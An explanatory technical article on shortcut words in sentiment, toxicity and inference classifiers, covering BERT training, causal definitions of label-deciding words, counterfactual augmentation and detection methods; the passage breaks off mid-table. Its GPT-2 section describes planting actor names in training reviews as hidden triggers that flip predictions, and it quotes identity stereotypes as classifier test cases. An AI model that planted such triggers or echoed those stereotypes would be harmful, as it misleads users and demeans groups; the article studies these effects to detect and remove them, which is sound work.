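# Shortcut words in text classifiers, and counterfactual training examples built from word groups

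## Text classifiers and shortcut words

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Shops use classifiers to sort customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and websites use them to find abusive comments. Most classifiers learn from examples. Developers collect correctly labelled texts, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs mostly match the labels.

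The training examples give the correct label for each text but not the reason for it. If most reviews that mention Steven Spielberg are favourable, his name is good evidence of a favourable review, and the classifier will learn to give it weight, just as it does with "wonderful". A shortcut word is a word that a classifier uses as evidence for a label even though the word does not determine that label. "Wonderful", by contrast, is a label-deciding word, because replacing it with "dreadful" and leaving the rest of the text unchanged changes the correct label. Shortcut words often work very well as evidence, but not in texts where the usual link between the word and the label fails.

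### Sentiment, toxicity and inference

Most research on shortcut words uses one of three tasks. One is sentiment classification, where the label is positive or negative and often comes from a star rating. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) labeled each sentence in a set of Amazon Kindle book reviews by the rating of the whole review, counting four and five stars as positive and one and two stars as negative. This rule is crude, since a positive review can contain a complaint, but when they checked 500 sentences by hand, the label was right for 484.

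Toxicity detection is the task of deciding whether a comment is rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The labels come from human raters, who can disagree. Wang and Culotta used Wikipedia comments, each judged by up to ten people. They labeled a comment toxic if at least 70% of its raters found it toxic, and non-toxic if at most 50% did. A toxicity label therefore summarizes the raters' opinions, and it can depend on what they know about the people a comment describes.

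In natural language inference (NLI), a classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The premise "A woman is playing the guitar on stage" entails "A woman is making music", contradicts "The stage is empty" and is neutral towards "The woman is famous". A developer can also use an NLI classifier to identify topics, without training a separate topic classifier, by entering any text as the premise and "This text is about sport" as the hypothesis. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that receive no examples of the task they are tested on, compares NLI-based classifiers with other families.

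NLI also has candidate shortcut words. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that in MNLI, a standard collection of premise and hypothesis pairs, the word "never" is associated with contradiction at an odds ratio of 2.86. The odds that a pair is a contradiction are thus nearly three times as high when the word is present, even though a hypothesis containing "never" can follow from its premise. Ravuru and Srivastava caution that, for all three tasks, a correlation in the data does not show that a particular trained model relies on it.

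### From words to a probability

The simplest kind of classifier gives every word in its vocabulary one number, a weight. To classify a text it adds up the weights of the words present, which yields a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability that the text is positive:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of zero gives a probability of one half, and a large positive score gives a probability near one. This model is appealing because anyone can inspect its weights. When Wang and Culotta fitted one to sentences from film reviews, "enjoyable" and "masterpiece" had large positive weights, as expected, but so did "animated" and "spielberg". The name of Steven Seagal, an actor known for martial-arts films, had a stronger negative weight than the word "failure".

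Adding up weights ignores word order and context. Most work on shortcut words since about 2019 concerns a different kind of model. The best known is BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018 and which processes text in several stages.

A classifier like BERT first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 tokens, and a rare word becomes several tokens. Each token then becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe the starting embedding as the sum of three parts, which encode the token, its position, and (when the input is a pair, as in NLI) which of the two texts it belongs to. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the smaller version of the model, and each layer recomputes every token's numbers using those of the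 tokens to its left and right. As a result, "free" has a different final representation in "a free book" than in "a free country".

The model's parameters, 110 million in the smaller version, come from two rounds of training. The first, pretraining, needs no labels. Devlin and colleagues took about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, selected 15% of the tokens in each passage, and trained the model to predict them from the surrounding words. They replaced 80% of the selected tokens with a placeholder called the mask token, swapped 10% for random tokens, and left 10% unchanged. They did not mask every selected token because the placeholder never appears in ordinary text and they did not want the model to depend on seeing it. They also trained the model to judge whether one passage followed another in the original document. Later researchers also use the mask token to blank out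 a word and see how a classifier's output changes.

Fine-tuning turns the pretrained model into a classifier for one task. BERT puts an extra token at the start of every input, and the final numbers for that token serve as a summary of the whole text. Fine-tuning adds one small layer that converts the summary into a score for each label, then trains everything, old parameters and new, on labelled examples. A function called softmax converts the scores into output probabilities that add up to one:

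p(label k) = e^(s_k) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_K))

where s_k is the score for label k and K is the number of labels. Scores of 2 for positive and −1 for negative, for instance, give probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05. The classifier's prediction is the label with the highest probability. The probabilities carry more information than the label does, because a change of wording can move a prediction from 0.95 to 0.60 without reversing it. How far the output moves when someone changes a word, or several words together, is that edit's effect on the prediction.

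RoBERTa is BERT with a better training procedure. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded that BERT was badly undertrained, so they kept its basic design and trained it for longer, in larger batches, on more than 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16. They also chose new tokens to mask each time a passage came up, enlarged the vocabulary to 50,000 pieces, and dropped the task of judging whether two passages were consecutive, which turned out to be unnecessary.

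These models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and a developer can now skip training and ask a large language model for a label. Many still don't, mainly because of cost. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that fine-tuned models of the BERT family matched and often beat prompted large models, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. Stronger large models have come out since that comparison, and the advantage also varies with the task. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that some prompted models equalled or surpassed a fine-tuned one on sentiment, while fine-tuned models beat most of the large ones at recognising genre and topic. The small fine-tuned classifier is still a sensible choice for a company with a fixed list of labels and millions of texts to sort, so its faults are still worth understanding.

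### Why a good test score can mislead

The usual way to test a classifier is to set aside part of the labelled collection before training and measure accuracy, the share of correct predictions, on that held-out part. This helps detect a model that has memorised its training examples. It does little to reveal reliance on shortcut words, because the held-out texts come from the same source as the training texts and contain the same coincidental links between words and labels.

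A shortcut word can have little effect on a classifier's overall accuracy. Suppose that 2% of the reviews in a collection mention Spielberg and that 90% of those are favourable. A classifier that labels all of them positive gets every unfavourable Spielberg review wrong, but these make up only 0.2% of the collection, too little to notice in an overall score. If Spielberg then makes a bad film, as Wang and Culotta imagine, many unfavourable reviews will mention him, and the classifier will make many more errors.

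Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, ran something close to this as an experiment. They inserted actors' names into a small share of film reviews, so that Morgan Freeman mostly accompanied positive reviews and Adam Sandler negative ones, and trained a classifier on the result. On held-out text from the same source its accuracy was 75.5%. They then tested it on reviews in three conditions:

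| Test reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Name agrees with the label | 87.0% |
| No name added | 75.9% |
| Name points to the wrong label | 57.4% |

With two labels, guessing would score about 50%, so a misleading name cancelled most of what the classifier had learned about sentiment. The same-source score does not reveal this. Apart from the planted names, the set-up was also artificial because Grunenwald and colleagues kept the pretrained part of the model (a compact relative of BERT) fixed and trained only the final layer. A fully fine-tuned model might rely on the names more or less than theirs did.

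Average accuracy can hide the problem even without planted words. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT to detect toxicity in a large collection of online comments. Its overall accuracy was 92.6%, but its accuracy was 59.0% in the worst of sixteen groups of test comments, one for each combination of a label and one of eight identities that a comment might mention.

Another way to expose the fault is to have people make the fewest edits to a test example that change its correct label. Coincidental words then stay in place while the label changes. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) did this for NLI in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. A classifier trained on 500,000 pairs was right on 90.4% of the original test pairs but only 54.3% of those with a rewritten premise. For sentiment, Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations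 in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, report falls in accuracy of 10 to 37% on rewritten reviews. One of their classifiers had linked the word "free" to negative reviews and misclassified favourable reviews that contained it, apparently because disappointed Kindle readers often mention that the book was free.

The most common check for shortcuts doesn't require editing any text. Researchers train a classifier on one kind of text, the source domain, and test it on a dataset for the same task from elsewhere, the target domain. For example, they might train it on film reviews and test it on reviews of kitchen appliances. A drop in accuracy can be a sign of shortcuts, but even a model without them could do worse on kitchen reviews, because some of the words in those reviews don't appear in film reviews. This is why *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance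 on Shortcuts?* (2025) treats accuracy on outside data and freedom from shortcuts as separate qualities, and ranks question-answering models on each.

### Two sentences

The sentence "This Spielberg film was wonderful" helps show what counts as a shortcut word. It appears in *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search* (Song, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2023), which adapts it from Wang and Culotta. A classifier will almost certainly call the sentence positive, and it will be right, whether its prediction depends mostly on "wonderful" or on "Spielberg". To find out which, one could replace the name with another director's. No careful reader would change the label after that edit, so if the output probability changes much, the name was acting as a shortcut word.

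The other sentence, "They are good at making money", is harder. It looks harmless, but a classifier may label it toxic if "They" is replaced with "Jews". Song and colleagues attribute this to too much attention to words for particular groups, which is a real failing. Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer (2022), in *Identifying Implicitly Abusive Remarks about Identity Groups using a Linguistically Informed Approach*, point out that identity groups appear almost exclusively in abusive posts in existing datasets, so most classifiers wrongly learn to treat a group's name as a clue to abuse. Such a classifier is liable to flag "Muslims despise terrorism" too.

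But the swap also changes what the sentence means. The version about Jews repeats an old antisemitic stereotype, and a careful reader might well call it abusive. Song and colleagues cite Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021), *Implicitly Abusive Language*, as their source for the example, and that paper uses it to illustrate a stereotype that is abusive despite its positive tone. The same paper notes that a sentence can stop being abusive when the group changes, and gives "Women are good at making money" as an example. The annotation guidelines in *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) also warn that the same words can be toxic about one group and not about another. The original version may also be abusive, since *Understanding Abuse* (2017) discusses abusive posts in which "them" refers to an ethnic group.

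An edit can change the classifier's output, and it can also change the label a careful human reader would give. These effects need to be measured separately. With Spielberg the label stays the same, so any large change in the output is a fault. With the sentence about money, the output may change because the classifier has learned to treat the word "Jews" as a sign of abuse, or because the new sentence really is worse, and we cannot tell which from the probability alone. Harmless sentences about the same group are a better test. Wiegand and colleagues collected 2,221 English sentences about gay people, Jews, Muslims and women. All are negative in tone and 56% are abusive, so the same groups appear under both labels. One of the harmless sentences is "Jews grieve for Orlando", which contains no stereotype that could explain a classifier flagging it.

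Human labels are also somewhat disputable here. "Jews are industrious" counts as non-abusive in one dataset that Wiegand and colleagues examined. But *A Group-Specific Approach to NLP for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) lists the idea that Jewish people are financially successful and hardworking among the "seemingly benign" stereotypes that language models need to be tested for.

### The word-group remedy

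Song and colleagues propose ACWG, a method intended to make a classifier rely less on shortcut words and more on the words that determine the label. It scores the words in the training texts by how much each contributes to a trained model's predictions, then searches each text for the combination of words that most changes the prediction. It rewrites that combination to produce a counterfactual example (a text whose correct label should now be the opposite) and trains the classifier on the original and rewritten texts together. Ideally, "This Spielberg film was wonderful" would be paired with "This Spielberg film was dreadful", so that the name no longer helps the classifier tell the labels apart. But the search chooses words by their effect on the prediction, and no human reader checks whether replacing them changes the correct label. If a classifier relies heavily enough on "Spielberg",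 the method may select that name for replacement.

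## What separates a shortcut word from a word that decides the label

Whether ACWG has picked the right word depends on what it means for a word to decide the label. Wang and Culotta call a word causal in a document if, all else being equal, one would expect it to be a determining factor in the document's label. In their example, a Kindle review that reads "This was a free book that sounded boring to me", "boring" is mainly responsible for the negative label, while "free" conveys nothing negative by itself.

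### Words as treatments

*Feature Selection as Causal Inference* (Paul, 2017) adapts the definition from medical trials. The document is the patient, the word is the treatment, and the label is the outcome. As in the statistics of such trials, there are two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the correct label of a text that contains the word, and Y(0) is the correct label of the same text after only that word is replaced. If the two labels differ, the word decides the label. Replacing "boring" with "interesting" changes the correct label from negative to positive, while replacing "free" with "short" leaves it negative.

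Y(0), the label after a word is replaced, depends on the replacement. Replacing "boring" with "dull", for example, would not change the label. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) therefore consider how likely the label is to change when the word is replaced with a random word that fits the context. By this measure, a word can decide the label to a greater or lesser degree.

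The "correct" label for an edited text has to be the one a careful reader would give it. If it were the star rating the reviewer originally gave, no word would ever decide it, because that rating doesn't change when someone else later edits the review. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) notes that the direction of cause is often debatable. The writer may have had the label in mind while writing, or an annotator may have chosen the label after reading the text. The definition makes sense only on the second view.

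A harder problem is that ordinary datasets don't contain the same review both with and without a given word. Drug trials get around this by assigning patients to treatment at random, but researchers can't randomly assign words to existing reviews. Paul uses matching instead. The method estimates, from the other words in each review, how likely that review was to contain the word in question. It then pairs reviews that contain the word with reviews that were about equally likely to contain it but don't. In a collection of doctor reviews, "said" had a stronger correlation with negative ratings than "horrible" did, because patients tended to use it when complaining about things like the office staff. Matching moved "said" from fifth to tenth place among the words most closely tied to the label, which is still high for a word with no sentiment.

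Wang and Culotta match single sentences, such as "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" and "it works under the direction of kevin". Both are positive, which is evidence that the name does not affect the label.

### Where a misleading link comes from

If a word doesn't decide the label, something else must explain why the two occur together. Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms apart from chance. An arrow in the table means "influences".

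| Mechanism | Path | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The label generates the word | label → writer's habit → word | People told to contradict a photo caption sometimes write that someone is "sleeping" |
| A common cause produces both | label ← type of restaurant → word | Fast-food restaurants get low ratings and mentions of "drive-thru" |
| Selection depends on both | label → inclusion in the dataset ← film genre → word | Only excellent horror films get into the collection |

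The contradiction example comes from SNLI, an NLI collection built on photo captions. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) describes how paid workers saw a caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. They therefore wrote each sentence to fit a label, and workers in a hurry fell back on habits. For false sentences, they used "sleeping" because it contradicts any activity, and "cat" because so many of the photos showed dogs. A simple classifier that saw only the workers' sentences, without the captions, labelled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI correctly. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35% on either.

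The restaurant example is Paul's. "Drive-thru" is neutral, but it appears in reviews of places that customers tend to rate badly.

Selection can create a link between a word and a label that doesn't exist outside the dataset. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dataset restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. In this example, half the films in every genre are good, but most romantic comedies get enough reviews to be included, while only the best horror films do. The word "zombie" therefore predicts a high score in the dataset, even though horror films in general are no better than other films.

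Grunenwald and colleagues created each mechanism in real text to test a training method called invariant risk minimisation. They inserted marker words that usually agreed with the label, let a hidden coin flip influence both the label and the inserted word, or discarded texts until most of the remaining ones showed the link between word and label. Classifiers trained the ordinary way learned the misleading link in every case, and their accuracy fell when the researchers reversed it.

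A word can accompany a label equally often under all three mechanisms, but the right correction depends on the mechanism. Veitch and colleagues show this for a classifier that truly ignores some irrelevant property, such as genre. If the label shapes the text, as when a reviewer's opinion shapes the review, the predictions should not vary with genre among texts that share a label. If the text shapes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and a common cause links the label to genre, the predictions should not vary with genre at all. The two conditions generally conflict, and a developer who enforces the wrong one may leave the shortcut in place or discard useful evidence.

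### Is every single-word link an artefact?

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) reject the distinction between shortcut words and words that decide the label. They argue that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and a label is an artefact, including the one for "amazing".

1. Any word can occur in texts with either label, because negation, sarcasm or metaphor can reverse what it contributes.
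2. A competent reader therefore works out the label from how the words combine, and would not settle it on one word alone.
3. A classifier that profits from one word's correlation has learned how often people use that word in a certain kind of text, which is different from learning how words make meaning.
4. So in a dataset that tests understanding, no word should shift the odds by itself. With K labels, the probability of each label given any one word should be 1/K.

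Any departure from 1/K then comes from how people gathered the data. Gardner and colleagues treat the fourth step as the assumption that defines a class of tasks they call competency problems, and they use the other steps to support it.

They also model how the departures arise. Take a balanced world where half of all texts containing "amazing" are positive, and a collector who throws out each negative one with probability r. For every positive text that the collector keeps, 1 − r negative ones survive on average, so the positive share is

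p(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r)

When r is one half, the share is two thirds. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change the share and only makes the departure easier to detect. The formula roughly describes the outcome of human bias, and Gardner and colleagues do not present it as a psychological theory.

Their test for an artefact compares the observed share p̂ of a label, among n occurrences of a word, with the expected share p₀ = 1/K:

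z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

SNLI has three labels and a vocabulary of 28,000 words, so Gardner and colleagues set a strict threshold, a z of about 5. To cross it, a word that occurs 100 times must accompany one label about 57% of the time, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%, barely more than a third. By this test, "for" and "to" are artefacts of the neutral label. A classifier trained on SNLI did learn associations of this kind. When they fed it single words, the 50 words most tied to a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the 50 least tied to it.

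"Wonderful" fits the argument's first premise, since "It would have been wonderful with a different cast" is a complaint. But in "This Spielberg film was wonderful", the label depends on "wonderful" and not on "Spielberg", yet the 1/K rule puts both words in the same class. Gardner and colleagues accept this consequence for "amazing". They say a developer who wants accurate labels for film reviews should exploit such words, while a researcher who wants to know whether a machine understands how people express sentiment should control for them. Their conclusion is therefore about the design of tests, and a shop can still use "wonderful" to sort its reviews as long as most customers who write it mean it.

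They also allow exceptions. One of their tasks is deciding whether a prepositional phrase belongs to the verb or the noun before it. When the verb is "have", a phrase starting with "of" almost never belongs to it, and they say in a footnote that this pattern is not an artefact.

The fourth step is the weakest part of the argument. Context can reverse a word, but that doesn't mean it does so half the time. Eisenstein shows how strong an assumption this step needs with a toy grammar of sentences such as "The pizza was delicious". Suppose that positive and negative sentences are equally common, and that 90% of each use "was" and 10% use "wasn't". "Delicious" then appears in positive sentences with "was" and in negative ones with "wasn't", so 90% of the sentences that contain it are positive. This link exists even though no collector discarded anything, because people negate adjectives less often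 than they assert them. In this set-up, it would vanish only if they negated adjectives half the time. Even then, replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" would still reverse the label of any given sentence.

"Pizza", by contrast, predicts a positive label if reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, but swapping it for "sushi" never changes the label. So a word can be informative without affecting the label, or the reverse. Eisenstein concludes that word counts alone cannot identify which correlations will mislead a classifier. That takes knowledge of the task, such as knowing that the sentiment of a film review should not depend on who the actors are. The link between "pizza" and positive labels is also less stable than the one for "delicious", because tastes vary between groups of reviewers far more than the meaning of "delicious" does.

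Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept the first premise and follow it further. Consider four training texts:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Every word appears once under each label, so the set passes the 1/K rule. A classifier can still memorise word pairs, and will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs would only move the problem to longer phrases, and a dataset balanced for every combination up to the length of its longest text would leave a classifier nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that default meanings are useful. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows nothing else about the situation should assume the recipient is happy.

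These replies refute the claim that all links between a single word and a label are artefacts, but they don't count against the more modest advice to test classifiers on texts where "wonderful" is not praise.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Joshi and colleagues replace the single category of spurious words with two properties. A word is necessary if changing it would probably change the label, and sufficient if adding it to a text that lacks it would probably produce the label. "Spielberg" is neither. "Not" is necessary in the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", which contradicts a premise about the differential compounding over time, but it isn't sufficient, because adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis does not reliably produce a contradiction. A whole sentence like "the movie is brilliant" is nearly sufficient for a positive label.

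Researchers had called both "Spielberg" and "not" spurious, but a good classifier should ignore "Spielberg" and has to use "not". Joshi and colleagues showed the difference by gradually erasing information about a feature from a classifier's internal representations. Their irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to the end of some NLI hypotheses, mostly neutral ones. Erasing it barely affected accuracy. Their necessary feature was the word overlap between premise and hypothesis, and erasing it caused a large drop. Some of that drop may come from losing other information too, since word overlap is related to much else in a sentence pair and an added "!!" is not. Even so, the result suggests that remedies shouldn't treat every suspicious feature as noise.

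### Three hard cases

It is uncertain why "free", which looks like a clear shortcut word in Kindle reviews, is linked to negative labels. Disappointment may lead readers to mention the price, in which case the label causes the word. Or people may download free books carelessly and end up with more that they dislike, in which case the price causes both the word and the label. Sometimes "free" does decide the label. "I'm just glad it was free" is a complaint, but it stops being one if "long" replaces "free". In "free of typos", replacing "free" with "full" turns praise into criticism.

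Negation in NLI is harder, because the same word can both decide the label and be a shortcut in the same text. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and a worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Removing "not" (and adjusting "any") would remove the contradiction, so "not" decides the label here. But a classifier that predicts "contradiction" whenever "not" appears, regardless of the premise, is using the word as a shortcut.

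The strength of the link also depends on who wrote the sentences. *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian collection, has one part written by lay workers and another written by experts. The three words most tied to contradiction were all negations in the lay workers' part, but only one of the top three was a negation in the experts' part. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) describes pairs built from questions and answers about films, where negation words no longer marked the pairs without entailment.

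Swapping the word works well as a test for "Spielberg", but it doesn't show whether a classifier uses "not" properly, because swapping "not" should change the prediction. The alternative is to keep the feature and vary the rest of the text, but then the result depends on what else varies, as Joshi and colleagues found with word overlap. On pairs with high overlap and no entailment, a RoBERTa classifier scored 56.2% in HANS, a purpose-built test set, and 93.6% in MNLI. The HANS pairs use constructions that are rare in MNLI, so the low score may partly reflect unfamiliar grammar.

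Early toxicity classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found that "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in that data but only 0.5% of comments overall. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, reported that 57.4% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments. They treat this difference as a selection effect, assuming that identity words would be independent of toxicity in an ideal world and that social prejudice determines which texts from that world reach the dataset.

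That is convenient mathematically, but it describes real comments strangely. Some people chose "gay" because they wanted to insult someone, so the process was closer to the label generating the word. When a commenter calls an article "so gay", the word is the insult, and replacing it with "long" would change the label. In "I am a gay man", the word is not an insult and does not decide the label.

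Human raters can also disagree about whether a word decides the label. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compares the judgements of LGBTQ raters with those of a control group. In the control group, 80% of raters called the comment "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, while none of the LGBTQ raters did. Replacing "gay" with "older" would presumably change the control group's label but not the LGBTQ group's, so whether the word decides the label depends on whose label counts as correct. The control raters may have been reacting to the word alone, as a classifier that relies on the shortcut does. If so, such a classifier would score well on held-out labels from the same raters.

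Even when the label is agreed, the same word can affect it in one text and not in another. The title "Titanic" normally has no bearing on whether a review is favourable, but Joshi and colleagues give the example "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", where the judgement depends entirely on the title. They also give an example where "not" does not affect the label. The premise is "The woman was happy", and in the hypothesis she angrily remarks "This will not work!". The contradiction comes from "angrily".

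Wang and Culotta's definition allows for this because it applies to a word in a particular document, but their procedure draws up one list of causal words for a whole dataset and replaces them wherever they occur. Leaving "free" off the list is right for the boring book but wrong for the one that is free of typos.

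## Why pretrained models rely on shortcut words, and how reliance is shown

Because training examples come without the reasons for their labels, a classifier learns whatever predicts those labels best.

### What training rewards

Fine-tuning searches for the parameters, θ, that make the average error over the N training texts as small as possible:

average loss = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here x_i is a text, y_i is its label, and f_θ(x_i) is the model's output probabilities. The loss ℓ is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. It is close to zero when p is close to one and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The formula doesn't represent the reason for a label, so a shortcut word can lower the loss just as a label-deciding word can. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about safety filters in *Safety Reconstructed*. Any function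 that separates the two classes in the training data is good enough, and the loss doesn't require the model to account for the rest of the text.

Suppose that an actor's name appears in 100 training reviews, 90 of them positive, and in 100 reviews from elsewhere, 50 of them positive. If a classifier had only the name to go on, its average loss would be as follows, where p is the probability it gives to "positive":

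| | Ignores the name (p = 0.5) | Uses the name (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Training reviews | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Reviews from elsewhere | 0.69 | 1.20 |

An output of 0.9 is the best possible on the training reviews, but on other reviews it is worse than an output of 0.5, because the classifier is 90% confident but right only half the time.

The name can override other evidence in a review. Suppose the other words make a review 80% likely to be negative, which is odds of 4 to 1, while the name favours "positive" at 9 to 1. If the two labels are equally common, and the name and the other words are independent given the label, the odds multiply. The odds that the review is positive are then 9 × 1/4 = 2.25, a probability of 0.69, so "positive" is the better prediction in the training collection. Elsewhere the name carries no information and the correct probability is 0.20, so the classifier will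 get most reviews of this kind wrong.

A model can learn to rely on the name even when the reviews also contain words that decide the label. In the simple model that adds up word weights, each training step changes a word's weight in proportion to the sum of (y − p) over the reviews that contain it, where y is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, and p is the predicted probability that the review is positive. At the start p is 0.5 for every review, so the 90 positive reviews contribute +0.5 each and the 10 negative ones −0.5 each, a total of +40. If words like "wonderful" already made every prediction nearly certain and correct, the total would be close to zero. The name therefore gains weight early, while the model is still learning the other words, and it remains useful wherever those words leave the label uncertain.

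Pretraining doesn't change what fine-tuning rewards, though it can make better evidence easier to learn. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments with ordinary fine-tuning, RoBERTa, which is more heavily pretrained than BERT, scored 74.5% on HANS, the word-overlap test, while BERT scored 52.4%. On toxicity, RoBERTa's accuracy in the worst group of comments was 55.7%, about three points below BERT's. More pretraining seems to have reduced reliance on word overlap but not on the link between identity words and toxicity.

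### Planted names inside GPT-2

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) inserted actors' names into film reviews, as Grunenwald and colleagues later did, and traced the names' effect through the model's components. They used GPT-2, an older OpenAI model in which each token's numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it. The prompt contained a review and two options, A for negative and B for positive, and the researchers compared the model's scores for the two letters.

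Their training set had 24,862 reviews, each shortened to two sentences. One actor, called Good, appeared only in positive reviews, and another, called Bad, only in negative ones. The planted names were in 72 reviews, about 0.3% of the set. For testing, they took roughly 10,000 other reviews and made three versions of each, with the original name, the Good actor's name or the Bad actor's name. The accuracies below are averages over four training runs.

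| Test reviews | Good actor | Original name | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. When the names were in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every test review with a misleading name. When each name was in only 0.1% of the training reviews (about 25), a misleading name still lowered accuracy by about four points, even though a fifth of those training reviews had the opposite label.

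To find where this happens, Eshuijs and colleagues examined the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its feed-forward blocks, which transform each token's numbers separately. They ran a positive review containing the Bad actor's name through the model, then ran it again with a random name of the same gender and length and saved every component's output from this second run. Next, they repeated the first run with one component's output replaced by its saved output. If this changed the gap between the scores for A and B, that component carried some of the name's effect. Over 200 reviews, three attention heads in late layers produced the largest changes, especially head 2 of layer 11.

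The first feed-forward block also mattered. It appears to add information about the actor to the name's tokens, and the three heads then carry that information to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its label. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer was excited to see a Morgan Freeman film but dozed off at once. Since GPT-2 reads from left to right, the numbers at "Freeman" can't reflect the dozing off, yet they can already favour a label. Eshuijs and colleagues call this a premature decision. But the heads act at the end of the prompt, where the rest of the review is also available, so the model could still have given the later words more weight. BERT reads in both directions, so its numbers for a name can reflect later words, and the finding may not hold for BERT in this form.

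To measure how much of the effect takes this route, an experiment put a random name in the review and copied in only the activity that the Bad actor's name produces along the path from the first block through the three heads. In positive reviews, the Bad actor's name had lowered accuracy by 19.5 points, and the copied path alone lowered it by 11.0. In negative reviews, the name had raised accuracy by 16.6 points, and the path alone raised it by 11.4. The rest of the effect, about 44% in positive reviews and 31% in negative ones, must come from other parts of the model.

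Switching off the heads that most strongly favoured a label reduced the average accuracy loss caused by a misleading name from 30 points to 6. Accuracy with the original names changed by less than a point. Most of the remaining loss came from negative reviews containing the Good actor, where accuracy doubled to 61.8% but was still 11 points below its level with the original names. Eshuijs and colleagues caution that later heads can compensate for disabled ones, and that other kinds of shortcut may work differently.

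They also used the heads to score individual words. The score multiplies the attention a head gives to a word by how strongly the word's representation in the model is linked to a label. Scoring takes one run of the model, while LIME, an older method, takes 3,000. The score separated planted names from random ones at least as well as LIME did. However, a model that uses the whole text properly may combine the information at the final full stop, which then gets a high score.

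### From correlation to use

Eshuijs and colleagues knew which words to examine because they had planted them. In ordinary data, researchers must first find candidate words and then show that a trained model uses them. Ravuru and Srivastava built UNMASK to do both.

The search starts with 5,000 training texts without their labels. GPT-4o, a large language model, reads them in small batches and proposes patterns that recur but shouldn't matter to the task. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, for example by checking whether the premise and hypothesis share more than two words. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description. After corrections and merging of near-duplicates, 172 of the original 625 candidates for MNLI remained.

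A statistical filter then compares these rules with the labels. To pass, a rule must raise the odds of some label by a factor of at least 1.5, and the increase must be larger than chance would explain, given the number of rules tested. The link must also hold in a separate 30% of the texts. The filter discards rules that are true of nearly every text with a given label and rules that predict their label poorly. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten highest-ranked rules.

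So far the search has used only the data. A screening step then tests the classifier on texts where a rule is true but the correct label is not the one linked to it. If the classifier predicts the linked label more often on these texts than when the rule is false, it may be using the pattern. All ten rules passed this screen for both BERT and RoBERTa, but another property of the same texts could explain the result.

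The decisive test is an edit. GPT-4o rewrites a text so that the rule becomes false while the correct label stays the same. The code confirms the first condition, and Qwen3-32B judges the second without seeing the original label. The effect on the prediction is

Δp = p(linked label | edited text) − p(linked label | original text)

Since the correct label hasn't changed, a classifier that ignores the pattern should give a Δp near zero. UNMASK counts the pattern as used if the average Δp is below −0.03 and the fall is statistically significant at the 1% level. The method depends on the edits preserving the label. A human reviewer checked 100 edits and found the label unchanged in 94. The doubtful cases were mostly slight changes of meaning, such as "never" becoming "rarely".

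BERT met the standard for nine of the ten MNLI rules and RoBERTa for six. Each model met it for the same rules in all three training runs. The table gives five of the rules.

| Pattern | Linked label | Odds ratio in the data | Average fall in BERT's probability | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 points | Both |
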